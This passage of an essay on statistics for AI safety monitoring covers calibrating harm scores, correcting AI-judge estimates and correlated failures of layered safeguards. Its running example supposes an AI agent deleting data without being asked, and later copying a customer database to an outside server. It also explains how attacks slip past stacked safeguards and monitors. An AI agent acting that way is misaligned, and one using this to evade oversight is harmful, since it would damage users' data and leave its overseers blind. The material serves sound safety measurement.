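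The company could avoid the circle by predicting what would happen without intervention, as it must when deciding whether to block. But it never observes this outcome for the tasks it blocks. If it blocks the top 100 tasks, its records contain 54 deletions in 9,900 tasks, a rate of 0.55% instead of the 1.14% it would have seen without blocking. Entering the blocked tasks as harmless would be worse than leaving them out, because the next recalibration would reduce the score of 0.60 to zero and the company would then let the most dangerous tasks run.

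Human review can bias the remaining labels. Suppose an engineer looks at 100 tasks with the same score and releases the 40 that seem safe, and 4 of these end in a deletion. The observed rate is 0.10, but 56 of the 60 blocked tasks would have ended in a deletion. Engineers choose which tasks to release using information that the score doesn't reflect, so the released tasks don't represent the others with the same score.

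One solution is to run a sample of the blocked tasks on a copy of the data, where deletions do no damage. Running ten of the 100 would yield about six deletions. That would rule out a risk near zero, but the 95% confidence interval would still extend from about 0.26 to 0.88. This works only if the sample is random and the copy behaves like the real system.

### What periodic relabelling can detect

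A company can label a new sample of tasks each month and compare how often harm occurred with the scores. This works well where harm is fairly common. If the scores are still calibrated, the expected number of deletions among 300 tasks with a score of 0.05 is 15, with a standard deviation of about 4. If the true rate has risen to 0.09, the expected number is 27. An alarm set at 23 or more deletions would have about an 80% chance of detecting that rise each month.

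Labeling 300 tasks would reveal almost nothing in the lowest group. If the deletion rate there doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, the chance of finding no deletion in those tasks falls only from 74% to 55%. The company would have to label around 9,000 tasks, the entire group, to have about an 80% chance of detecting the doubling while keeping the chance of a false alarm below 5%.

More labels don't reveal harm that the labeller can't recognise, or what blocked tasks would have done. The labeller can also change. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) says that correcting a language-model judge with human labels assumes that the labelled cases come from the same distribution as the later ones, and that neither the judge nor the human raters drift in between. The paper calls such drift the primary failure in production. If the company replaces its judge in the same month as its agent, either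 replacement could have caused a change in the measured frequency.

Under a monthly schedule, an update can also spoil the scores for up to a month before anyone notices. Shire and Kim recommend testing the threshold after every update with stored harmless prompts. They tried comparing the mean and spread of these prompts' scores before and after the update. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer, this check flagged 92% of those where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the rest. A check based on a drop in AUROC flagged only 2% of the combinations where the rate had doubled or halved. The company also needs stored harmful prompts, because harmless ones can't show whether the monitor has become worse at detecting harm. Neither set includes kinds of task that appeared after the company collected it, so only labels from current use can show how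 dangerous those tasks are.

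## Adding and averaging probabilities over many actions

To forecast next month's deletions, the company adds up the scores of thousands of tasks. The tasks are unlikely to be independent, because one faulty update to the agent could affect many of them at once, but expected values add all the same. If X and Z are the losses from two tasks, then

$$E[X+Z]=\sum_{x,z}(x+z)\,P(x,z)=\sum_{x,z}x\,P(x,z)+\sum_{x,z}z\,P(x,z)=E[X]+E[Z]$$

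The last step works because summing P(x, z) over every possible z gives P(x), however the two losses are related. The same argument applies to any number of tasks.

Suppose two tasks each have a probability of 0.05 of ending in a deletion.

| Relation between the tasks | No deletion | One | Two | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9025 | 0.095 | 0.0025 | 0.10 |
| Both fail or neither does | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
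| Never both | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The chance of at least one deletion differs from row to row, but the expected number is always 0.10.

### How much calibration a total needs

For a total over all n tasks, calibration on average is enough. It requires E[S] = E[Y], and additivity turns this into

$$E[S_1+\dots+S_n]=n\,E[S]=n\,E[Y]=E[Y_1+\dots+Y_n]$$

The company may also want a total for one band of scores, such as the tasks it lets run. Let B be 1 for a task whose score lies in the band and 0 for any other task. If the scores are calibrated, the average of Y among tasks with score S is S, so

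$$E[YB]=E\big[E[Y\mid S]\,B\big]=E[SB]$$

and the forecast for the band is right. Conversely, forecasts that are right for every band are also right for a band containing a single score, which is what calibration at that score means. The raw scores scaled down to sum to 114 fail this test, since they forecast about 43, 43 and 28 deletions for the three groups instead of 9, 45 and 60.

Errors in yes-or-no verdicts also cancel. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that a language-model judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. These errors shifted the measured rate by only four percentage points because the false positives offset half of the false negatives. The judge is therefore more useful for estimating a rate than for deciding a particular case.

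### Steps that depend on earlier steps

An agent's later actions depend on its earlier ones, so the probability of harm changes as it works. Let Y_t be 1 if step t causes a harm event, and let p_t be the probability of that event given everything that happened before step t. Averaging p_t over all possible histories gives the overall probability of harm at step t, so E[Y_t] = E[p_t]. Adding over T steps gives

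$$E[Y_1+\dots+Y_T]=E[p_1+\dots+p_T]$$

Suppose the agent's first step deletes data with probability 0.05. The second step deletes data with probability 0.40 if the first step did, and with probability 0.02 if it didn't. The two steps' probabilities add up to 0.45 in the 5% of runs where the first step deletes data, and to 0.07 in the rest. The average of these sums over all runs is 0.089, which is the expected number of deletions per run.

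Scores should be added only if they refer to separate events. At successive points in a response, ProbGuard estimates the probability that the finished response will be unsafe. If it gives 0.05 at twenty points, adding them to get 1 would count the same possible outcome twenty times.

### When severity varies

So far every deletion has taken 15 hours to repair. Now let L be the loss a task would cause if it ended in a deletion, so that every task has an L whether or not the agent deletes anything. The expected harm per task is E[YL]. By the definition of covariance,

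$$E[YL]=E[Y]\,E[L]+\mathrm{Cov}(Y,L)$$

Multiplying the mean probability of harm by the mean severity gives the expected harm only if probability and severity have zero covariance, as is the case when the two are independent.

Suppose a deletion costs 100 hours in the top-scored group and 1 hour elsewhere. The expected harm is 60 × 100 + 54 × 1 = 6,054 hours. A survey of what each task could destroy would give a mean severity of 1.99 hours over all tasks. Multiplying the mean probability by this mean severity gives 10,000 × 0.0114 × 1.99, or 227 hours, which misses 96% of the expected harm. The company could avoid the error by using incident records to find the mean severity of the tasks that ended in a deletion. That mean is 53.1 hours, and multiplying it by the 114 deletions gives about 6,054 hours.

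Multiplying the means can also overestimate the total harm. If the harm from a deletion is 100 hours in the lowest group and 1 hour elsewhere, the true total is 1,005 hours, but the product of the means is about 10,270. Overestimates may be more common than underestimates where people already manage risks, because they work hardest to make the worst harms rare. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) lists twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The rank correlation between their frequency and severity is −0.81. On the paper's figures, frequency times severity averages about 11, whereas average frequency times average severity is about 2,500. The severities are rough judgments on a scale from 10 to 100,000, but no plausible adjustment to them would close this gap.

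Multiplying task by task avoids the problem only if the scores are right at each level of severity. Take the 900 tasks with a calibrated score of 0.05, and suppose a deletion costs 40 hours on a production database and 2.5 hours in a test folder. If the company multiplies 0.05 by each task's own severity and adds up the results, it gets 675 hours. But 39 of the 45 deletions are on production databases, so the true figure is 39 × 40 + 6 × 2.5 = 1,575 hours. Scores that satisfy E[Y | S, L] = S would give the right total, because then

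$$E[YL]=E\big[E[Y\mid S,L]\,L\big]=E[SL]$$

This is multicalibration with the levels of severity as the groups.

### Ratings that only give an order

Many risk assessments use ratings instead of probabilities and losses. The judge in *Safe for Whom?* rates the likelihood and severity of harm from a chatbot's advice on scales from 1 to 7. A severity of 7 includes complete financial ruin, and a severity of 2 includes a small financial loss. Suppose one piece of advice has a 1% chance of costing someone their entire savings of $500,000, and another is almost certain to cost them $50. If their likelihoods are rated 2 and 7, multiplying likelihood by severity gives 14 for both, but the expected losses are $5,000 and about $50.

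Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, attributes the error to the type of scale. An ordinal scale ranks things without fixing the distances or ratios between them, so multiplying its values has no defined meaning. Any other numbers in the same order would be equally valid labels, but switching to them can change which of two products is larger. For example, a risk rated 2 for likelihood and 6 for severity scores 12, which is lower than the 16 for a risk rated 4 on both. If the seven severity levels are renumbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, the first risk scores 64 and the second 32.

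The judge in *Safe for Whom?* combines its ratings using rules instead of multiplying them. One rule gives an overall safety rating of 2 or 3 if likelihood is at least 5 or severity is at least 6. Both pieces of advice above would fall under that rule, before any adjustment for safeguards. When the judge knew the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the average overall rating fell from 5 to 3. This is evidence that the advice was less safe for that user, but because the rating is still ordinal, the drop doesn't measure how much the expected harm rose. *Safe for Whom?* also advises caution about the exact size of the difference.

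Risk matrices, which assign a level such as "low" or "high" to each combination of frequency and severity, have the same weakness. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, shows that typical matrices may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also proves that they can do worse than random guessing when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. In his example, as Vatanpour and colleagues explain it, frequency equals a constant minus severity. Suppose the constant is 0.75, both scales run from 0 to 1, and "high" starts above 0.5. For hazards that are low on both scales, frequency times severity is between 0.125 and 0.141. Hazards that are high on one scale are rated "medium", even though their products are all below 0.125.

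Krisper repeats an example that Cox and colleagues took from a US military standard. A one-ounce fuel leak that happens five times an hour adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, but the matrix rates it below one ten-pound leak a week.

It is less clear how often this misleads people in practice. In the blood-infection data, the "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but every "medium" hazard had a higher calculated risk than every "low" one. Vatanpour and colleagues found reversals only after adding hypothetical hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. They conclude that a matrix can inform a decision but shouldn't determine it.

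### What the expected total hides

Dependence between tasks doesn't affect the expected number of deletions, but it greatly affects how far the actual number may be from that expectation. If the tasks are independent, the variance of the total is the sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks. The three groups contribute 9.0, 42.8 and 24.0, so the standard deviation is √75.7, or about 8.7. The company can then expect about 97 to 131 deletions in most months.

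The table compares this with two kinds of dependence. In the second row, a single cause, such as the quality of that month's update, takes a random value between 0 and 1, and each task fails if the value is below that task's failure probability. In the third row, there is a 1.14% chance that all 10,000 tasks fail, and otherwise none do.

| Relation between tasks | Expected deletions | Standard deviation | Median | Chance of 1,000 or more |
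|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 114 | 8.7 | 114 | Almost 0 |
| Shared cause | 114 | 376 | 100 | 5% |
| All fail together | 114 | 1,062 | 0 | 1.14% |

The scores are identical and calibrated in the first two rows, so you can't tell from them which row describes the company. Even weak dependence between tasks matters. If every task has a failure probability of 0.0114, a correlation of only 0.01 between each pair of tasks raises the standard deviation of the total from 10.6 to 107. A company with enough engineers to repair 200 deletions a month needs to know about this correlation as well as the expected total.

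Dependence also makes a clean record less reassuring. If all tasks in a month fail together or not at all, the company has an 87% chance of seeing no deletions in a year. After those 120,000 harmless tasks, the 3/n formula would put the harm rate below 1 in 40,000, when the true rate is 1 in 88. The formula fails because the 120,000 tasks amount to only twelve independent cases.

Scores that take earlier outcomes into account can track such failures. When all tasks fail together, the first one has a probability of 0.0114, and once it has failed, each of the others has a probability of 1. The sum of these updated probabilities is therefore never more than one deletion away from the actual count, even in a month when the original forecast of 114 is 9,886 too low. But the updated sum only becomes available during the month, which is too late for planning how many engineers to hire.

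### Who bears the risk

A company that pays for all repairs may care only about the total cost. When the harm falls on other people, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern) argues that policies with the same total expected harm can differ morally. For example, one policy might be certain to harm a particular person, while another gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. Both have one expected victim, but people find it particularly troubling when one person bears all the risk. People also judge a policy that harms 1,000 out of 100,000 people differently if the victims all come from one disadvantaged group than if they are chosen at random.

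One response, which Beckers and colleagues take from Heidari and colleagues (2021), is to replace each probability p with a weight w(p) before adding. The result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose we compare a 1% risk of harm to each of 100 people with certain harm to one person. If w treats a 1% risk as zero, the shared risk has a weighted harm of 0 and the certain harm has a weighted harm of 1. If w(p) is the square root of p, the shared risk has a weighted harm of 10, ten times that of the certain harm. People's behaviour supports both kinds of weighting. They tend to ignore the small risk of a fatal crash when they choose how fast to drive, but many Americans avoided flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The switch to driving increased the number of deaths, which is a good reason not to use such weights to forecast harm, even if they describe how people feel about it.

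Beckers and colleagues also propose adding a fixed penalty when the average harm to a group chosen in advance exceeds the average over everyone by more than a set amount. Suppose the company works for 100 clients, each with 100 tasks, and the top-scored tasks all belong to one client. That client can expect 60 deletions, while the average is 1.14, so the penalty applies if the permitted excess is 10. The penalty would be the same if the client could expect 20 deletions, so the rule detects a concentration of harm but doesn't measure how bad it is. Someone still has to choose the groups, the permitted excess and the penalty, because forecasts don't determine them.

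### Three estimates of a harm rate

The company may want to know its harm rate without labelling every task. The simplest estimate is the mean raw score, which is 2.4% in the running example, but the true rate is 1.14%. The mean recalibrated score is also 1.14%, provided the harm frequency at each score hasn't changed. In *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) calculate such means for image generators, using scores recalibrated against human labels. They also calculate the share of images that an automatic judge flags.

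The third estimate corrects the flag rate for false alarms and misses. It uses Rogan and Gladen's 1978 formula, which earlier recovered the true base rate from a judge's verdicts. The formula subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flag rate, then divides the result by the difference between the share of harms caught and the false-alarm rate.

Suppose a second monitor flags 2% of the tasks, catches 80% of harms and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless tasks. The estimated rate of harm is (0.02 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or 1.27%. At the true rate of 1.14%, the monitor would flag 190 of 10,000 tasks on average instead of 200, a difference well within chance variation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the monitor must flag harmful cases more often than harmless ones. Otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

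The best estimate depends on what has changed since the data were labelled. The third estimate in the table below uses flags from the original monitor, which flags only the group with the highest scores. The last row describes a month with 200 tasks in that group instead of 100, 100 fewer tasks in the lowest-scored group, and the same frequency of harm at each score as before.

| Situation | True deletions | Sum of raw scores | Sum of recalibrated scores | Corrected flag count |
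|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 114 | 240 | 114 | 114 |
| Base rate doubles | 228 | 278 | 151 | 228 |
| Top group doubles | 174 | 299 | 174 | 305 |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends the corrected flag rate because it stays unbiased when only the base rate differs between the labelled cases and the new ones. The corrected rate is only unbiased if the monitor flags the same share of harmful cases in both sets, and likewise for harmless cases, which is not true in the last row. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* also describes an estimator that averages recalibrated judgments and then adds the average error on human-labelled cases. If those cases are a random sample of current tasks, the added term removes any overall bias, including bias left by poor recalibration.

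A corrected rate can be very uncertain. Suppose the company measured the second monitor's 1% false-alarm rate on 1,000 harmless tasks and its 80% catch rate on 100 harmful ones. The variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* then gives a 95% interval for the harm rate of about 0.4% to 2.1%. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. If the company instead uses 1,000 human labels on random tasks, counting the harms directly gives a standard error of 0.34 percentage points. Using those labels to check the monitor gives a standard error of 0.43 points, even if the monitor then scores an unlimited number of tasks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the monitor would be slightly better than direct counting. In the paper's tests on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, direct human evaluation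 also had lower variance than using any of the seven judges. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did better than human-only evaluation.

Corrected rates can be unreliable when the judge's error rates are estimated from few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the judge's specificity on a film catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviewers are similar, and sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge's positive rate is below its measured false-alarm rate of 3.2%. That measurement is based on 3 errors in 94 cases, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. A company whose harm monitor had the same error counts couldn't tell a harm rate of 1% from zero.

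The correction can't recover information from a monitor that misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge in production that detects about a fifth of the defects in conversations with transaction agents. When the judge reports a defect in 10% of cases, the corrected rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on the error rates assumed. The paper treats this range as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it measured how many kinds of defect the judge detected, whereas the formula needs the share of defective turns it detected. In another setting the judge flagged nothing, so no correction could distinguish a system without defects from one whose defects the judge misses.

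Comparing two agents is riskier still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that if a judge's error rates differ between two models, applying the same rates to both models biases the comparison. The bias grows as the denominator of the correction shrinks. On biology questions, one judge's denominator was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5. Using shared error rates on those questions favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

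Suppose the company replaces its agent with one that deletes data in 2% of tasks, and the second monitor catches only 40% of those deletions. The monitor flags 1.78% of tasks, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives a harm rate of 0.99%. The new agent therefore appears safer than the old one, although it deletes data nearly twice as often. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before sharing them across models, which requires some of the human labels that sharing was meant to save.

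## Multiplying probabilities along a chain or across safeguards

Sums of probabilities give the right expected number however the tasks affect one another. Products don't, because the probability that two things both happen depends on how often they go together. The rule that always holds is the chain rule:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

Here P(B | A) is the probability of B among the cases in which A happens. In a longer chain, each new factor is conditional on all the earlier events, so the factor for a third event C is P(C | A and B). Using P(B) in place of P(B | A) is correct only if A and B are independent.

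The two-step agent from the previous section deletes data at the first step with probability 0.05. It deletes data at the second step with probability 0.40 if it did so at the first, but with probability 0.039 overall. The probability that both steps delete data is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. Multiplying the two overall probabilities gives 0.05 × 0.039, or about 0.2%, a tenth of the true value.

Calibration doesn't prevent this error. A monitor that scored every first step 0.05 and every second step 0.039 would be perfectly calibrated on both, but the product of its scores would be ten times too low. Calibration matches each score to how often its own event happens, but doesn't constrain how often the two events happen together. The product is right if the second score is calibrated among the runs in which the first step deleted data, which multicalibration requires when those runs are one of its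 listed groups.

### Bounds that hold under any dependence

If A has probability p, B has probability q, and nobody knows how they are related, it is still certain that

$$\max(0,\ p+q-1) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(p, q)$$

The upper limit holds because two events can't both happen more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit follows from P(A or B) = p + q − P(A and B), which can't exceed 1. The same identity gives limits for at least one of the two events:

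$$\max(p, q) \;\le\; P(A \text{ or } B) \;\le\; \min(1,\ p+q)$$

For n events that each have probability p, the chance that all of them happen is at most p, and the chance that at least one happens is at least p and at most np (the union bound).

Suppose the company now puts two safeguards between the agent and its data, and each checks every command before it runs. The agent attempts 114 unrequested deletions in 10,000 tasks, and each safeguard misses 10% of them. If the misses are independent, about one deletion gets past both. Without that assumption, the expected number could be anywhere from 0 to 11.4. A third safeguard that also misses 10% would leave the upper limit at 11.4, so without evidence about how the misses are related, several safeguards together guarantee no more protection than the best one alone.

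### At least one event in many steps

A monitor that checks every step of a task has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the steps are independent and each has false-alarm rate p, the chance of no alarm in n steps is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table's rate of 5% per step is the example that *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses to distinguish alarm rates per step from alarm rates per task.

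| Steps in the task | Lowest possible | If independent | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64.2% | 100% |

A harmless ten-step task has an average of 0.5 false alarms in every column. At the lower limit, one task in twenty sets off the alarm at all ten steps. At the upper limit, half the tasks set it off exactly once. If an alarm sends the whole task to a reviewer, the company has to review between 500 and 5,000 of every 10,000 harmless tasks. Knowing the rate per step doesn't narrow that range.

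If some tasks are consistently more likely to set off alarms than others, the probability of at least one alarm per task moves towards the lower limit. If half the tasks have a 10% alarm rate at every step and the other half have none, the average is still 5%, but only 32.6% of ten-step tasks set off an alarm. For rare events, the independence formula and the union bound give nearly the same result. With a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each of 1,000 steps, the formula gives 9.5% and the bound gives 10%. Using the bound therefore loses little accuracy, and it holds however the steps depend on each other.

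Shared causes reduce the number of tasks with false alarms, but they also reduce the chance of detecting an attack. Suppose an agent needs ten steps to copy the customer database to an outside server, and the monitor flags each step with probability 0.30. If the steps are independent, the monitor flags at least one of them 97% of the time. If it instead flags this kind of copying at every step in 30% of cases and at no step in the rest, it detects the attack only 30% of the time. The argument that a long attack gives a monitor many chances to detect it therefore relies on independence.

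Repeated attempts can also be dependent. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that attackers use their failures to design the next attempt, so a model that treats attempts as independent and identical understates the risk of an eventual breach. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 18%. If the chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, that probability is 90%.

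### Two safeguards that miss together

One number, the correlation ρ between the two misses, is enough to fill the gap between the product and the true joint probability. The covariance of two yes-or-no events is P(A and B) − pq, and the correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)). Rearranging gives the identity that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use for layered defences:

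$$P(\text{both miss}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

| Correlation | Each misses 10% | Each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.3, about 4.2 of the company's 114 attempted deletions get past both safeguards, compared with 1.1 if the safeguards were independent, and repairs take 63 hours instead of 17. The second safeguard is still worth having, because one alone would let 11.4 through. But multiplying the miss rates underestimates the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the safeguards are better. At a correlation of 0.3, the joint rate is 3.7 times the product if each safeguard misses 10% of attempts, and 31 times if each misses 1%.

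A correlation is also hard to interpret when the miss rates differ. If one safeguard misses 1% of attempts and the other misses 10%, the correlation can't exceed 0.30, and at that value every attempt that gets past the better safeguard also gets past the other. It is clearer to report the share of the first safeguard's misses that the second also misses. In the example with two 10% miss rates and a correlation of 0.3, that share is 37%.

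The identity applies only if both safeguards see the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed show how easily a test can violate this condition. An attacker may find one wording that gets a request past the first safeguard and another that gets it past the second. A test that attacks each safeguard separately would record that both fail on this request, even though neither wording gets past both. What an attacker can do against the assembled system has to be tested separately, because earlier layers may change what later ones see. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, on small and fairly old language models, the assembled stack let more attacks through than estimated from separate tests in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

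### Why separately built systems fail together

Engineers who want independent failures often have separate teams build the components. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed why this isn't enough. Let θ(x) be the probability that a system picked at random from all those the teams might have built fails on case x. Two systems built without any contact both fail on that case with probability θ(x)². Averaging over cases gives

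$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the product of the two failure rates. A variance is never negative, so the true joint rate is at least the product, and it equals the product only if all cases are equally difficult.

Suppose 90% of attempted deletions are easy to recognise and each safeguard misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each misses 91%. Each then misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91, or 10%, overall. Both miss

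$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.91^2 = 0.083$$

which is more than eight times the 1% that the product gives. The safeguards don't influence each other in any way, and within each kind of case their errors are independent. They miss together because an attempt that gets past the first is hard with probability 91%. Adding more safeguards of the same sort helps slowly. Three of them all miss 7.5% of attempts, and ten of them still miss 3.9%.

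The company can multiply the probabilities if it does so within each kind of case and then averages the results, as in the sum above. To do this, it has to know which cases are hard.

Two safeguards can both miss fewer attempts than they would if their misses were independent, provided that different cases are hard for each. For two different kinds of system, the covariance between their difficulties replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the second safeguard's hard cases are a different 10%, all easy for the first, both miss only 0.19% of attempts. Using different kinds of safeguards therefore helps to the extent that it changes which cases are hard. Excluding pairs that included a guard model, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that how easily each harmful request succeeded without any defence accounted for 71% of the association between safeguards.

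### From programmers to language models

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in a 1986 experiment, which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Without communicating, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every version had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, most prominently in geometric calculations, accounted for most of these shared failures.

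Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

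Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a trio. If the programs had failed independently, a trio would have failed on only about 0.3 inputs on average, because 115 coincidences were expected by chance and each pair of programs belongs to 46 of the 17,296 possible trios.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortfall in programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would be expected if the programs failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. Using different prompts barely changed how often programs failed together, so a company that runs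 one model under two prompts shouldn't expect two independent monitors. Programs also failed together more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values.

Much of the evidence on language models comes from multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Agreement was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same company. The 60% figure can't be used as the rate at which two monitors both miss harm, because monitors that can answer only "harmful" or "harmless" always give the same answer when both are wrong, even if their errors are independent.

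A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to what a company with several safeguards needs to know. Each employer used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers' rankings were independent, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. With randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, and the models right to rank them low, so the result shows dependence between the models' decisions but not necessarily between their errors.

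Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Let c_obs be the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp the share expected from their accuracies alone if they were independent. The measure is

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two monitors that are each right 90% of the time would be right or wrong together in 82% of cases by chance. If both err in 3.7% of cases, they are both right in 83.7%, so c_obs is 87.4% and k is 0.30. For equally accurate yes-or-no monitors, k is the same as the correlation in the earlier formula. Goel and colleagues extend the measure to account for the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. By this measure, models' mistakes became more similar as the models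 became more capable.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures. The tasks may explain the difference, because a multiple-choice test gives every model the same plausible wrong answers, while a program can fail in many ways. It is therefore unsafe to assume that better monitors will fail together either more or less often.

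*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a rare direct measurement of how often many models fail at once, using a Spanish-language legal test. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all of them were wrong on 1.6%. If their errors were independent, all 15 would have been wrong on only 0.003%, even if each model had been wrong on half the questions. However, a few mistakes in the answer key would also cause all the models to be marked wrong on the same questions. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

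Correlated errors can also make forecasters seem more alike than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 for the errors of three language models on 568 questions. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, part of this correlation is unavoidable because the models are scored against the same outcomes. For example, two forecasters who both correctly give heads a probability of 0.5 make identical errors on every coin toss.

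*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven harm monitors and found that 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same harmful requests more often than they would if their misses were independent, though sometimes only slightly.

### Risk models that multiply steps

Some estimates of large-scale risk consist of a long product. Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, estimate the chance that someone who follows a plan from a language model completes every step of it. They treat each step as a separate trial. If the plan has n_j steps of type j, and each of those succeeds with probability p_j, the chance of completing the whole plan is

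$$p_1^{n_1}\, p_2^{n_2} \cdots p_m^{n_m}$$

A plan with five steps that each have a 0.9 chance of success and three that each have a 0.5 chance would succeed with probability 0.9⁵ × 0.5³, or 7.4%. Kim and Potluri show that replacing the step probabilities with their average changes the product little when the probabilities are close together. This finding doesn't cover dependence between steps, or estimates that are all wrong in the same direction. If each of ten estimates is 10% too low, their product is 65% too low.

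The steps of an attack are likely to be dependent because the same person carries them out. Suppose stealing the company's customer records takes five steps, and half of all attempts succeed at each one. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. But if half the attackers are experts who succeed at each step with probability 0.9, and the other half are beginners who succeed with probability 0.1, then 29.5% of attempts complete all five steps. This is the same effect as in Eckhardt and Lee's result, except that skill varies instead of difficulty.

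Touzet and colleagues recommend methods that represent such dependence explicitly. A **fault tree** starts from the unwanted event and traces it back to combinations of causes, joined by AND and OR. A deletion that gets through might be traced to an attempt by the agent AND either a miss by both safeguards OR a shared outage that switched both off. If the outage affects 1% of attempts and each safeguard independently misses 9.1% of the others, each misses 10% overall. Both fail in 1.8% of attempts, nearly twice the 1% that multiplying their miss rates gives. The analyst can also use the tree to list the smallest sets of causes that are enough for the deletion. An attempt plus an outage is one such set, so a third safeguard that depends on the same service wouldn't prevent this failure. If the analyst leaves out the outage, the tree gives the same wrong product as before.

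A **Bayesian network** draws an arrow from each cause to its effects and gives each effect a table of conditional probabilities. With arrows from "difficulty" to each safeguard's miss, and the rates from the earlier example, the network gives the joint miss rate of 8.3%. Once the first safeguard has missed an attempt, the network updates the probability that the second will miss it from 10% to 83%. For sequences, a Markov chain makes the probability of each step depend on the state after the previous step, as with the agent whose first deletion makes a second more likely.

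A **copula** is a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. For two miss rates u and v, the copula uv represents independence and min(u, v) represents complete positive dependence. The Gaussian copula, a common choice between these extremes, gives a joint miss rate of 3.2% for two 10% miss rates if its correlation parameter is 0.5. The correlation ρ between the misses themselves is different from this parameter, and is only 0.25 here.

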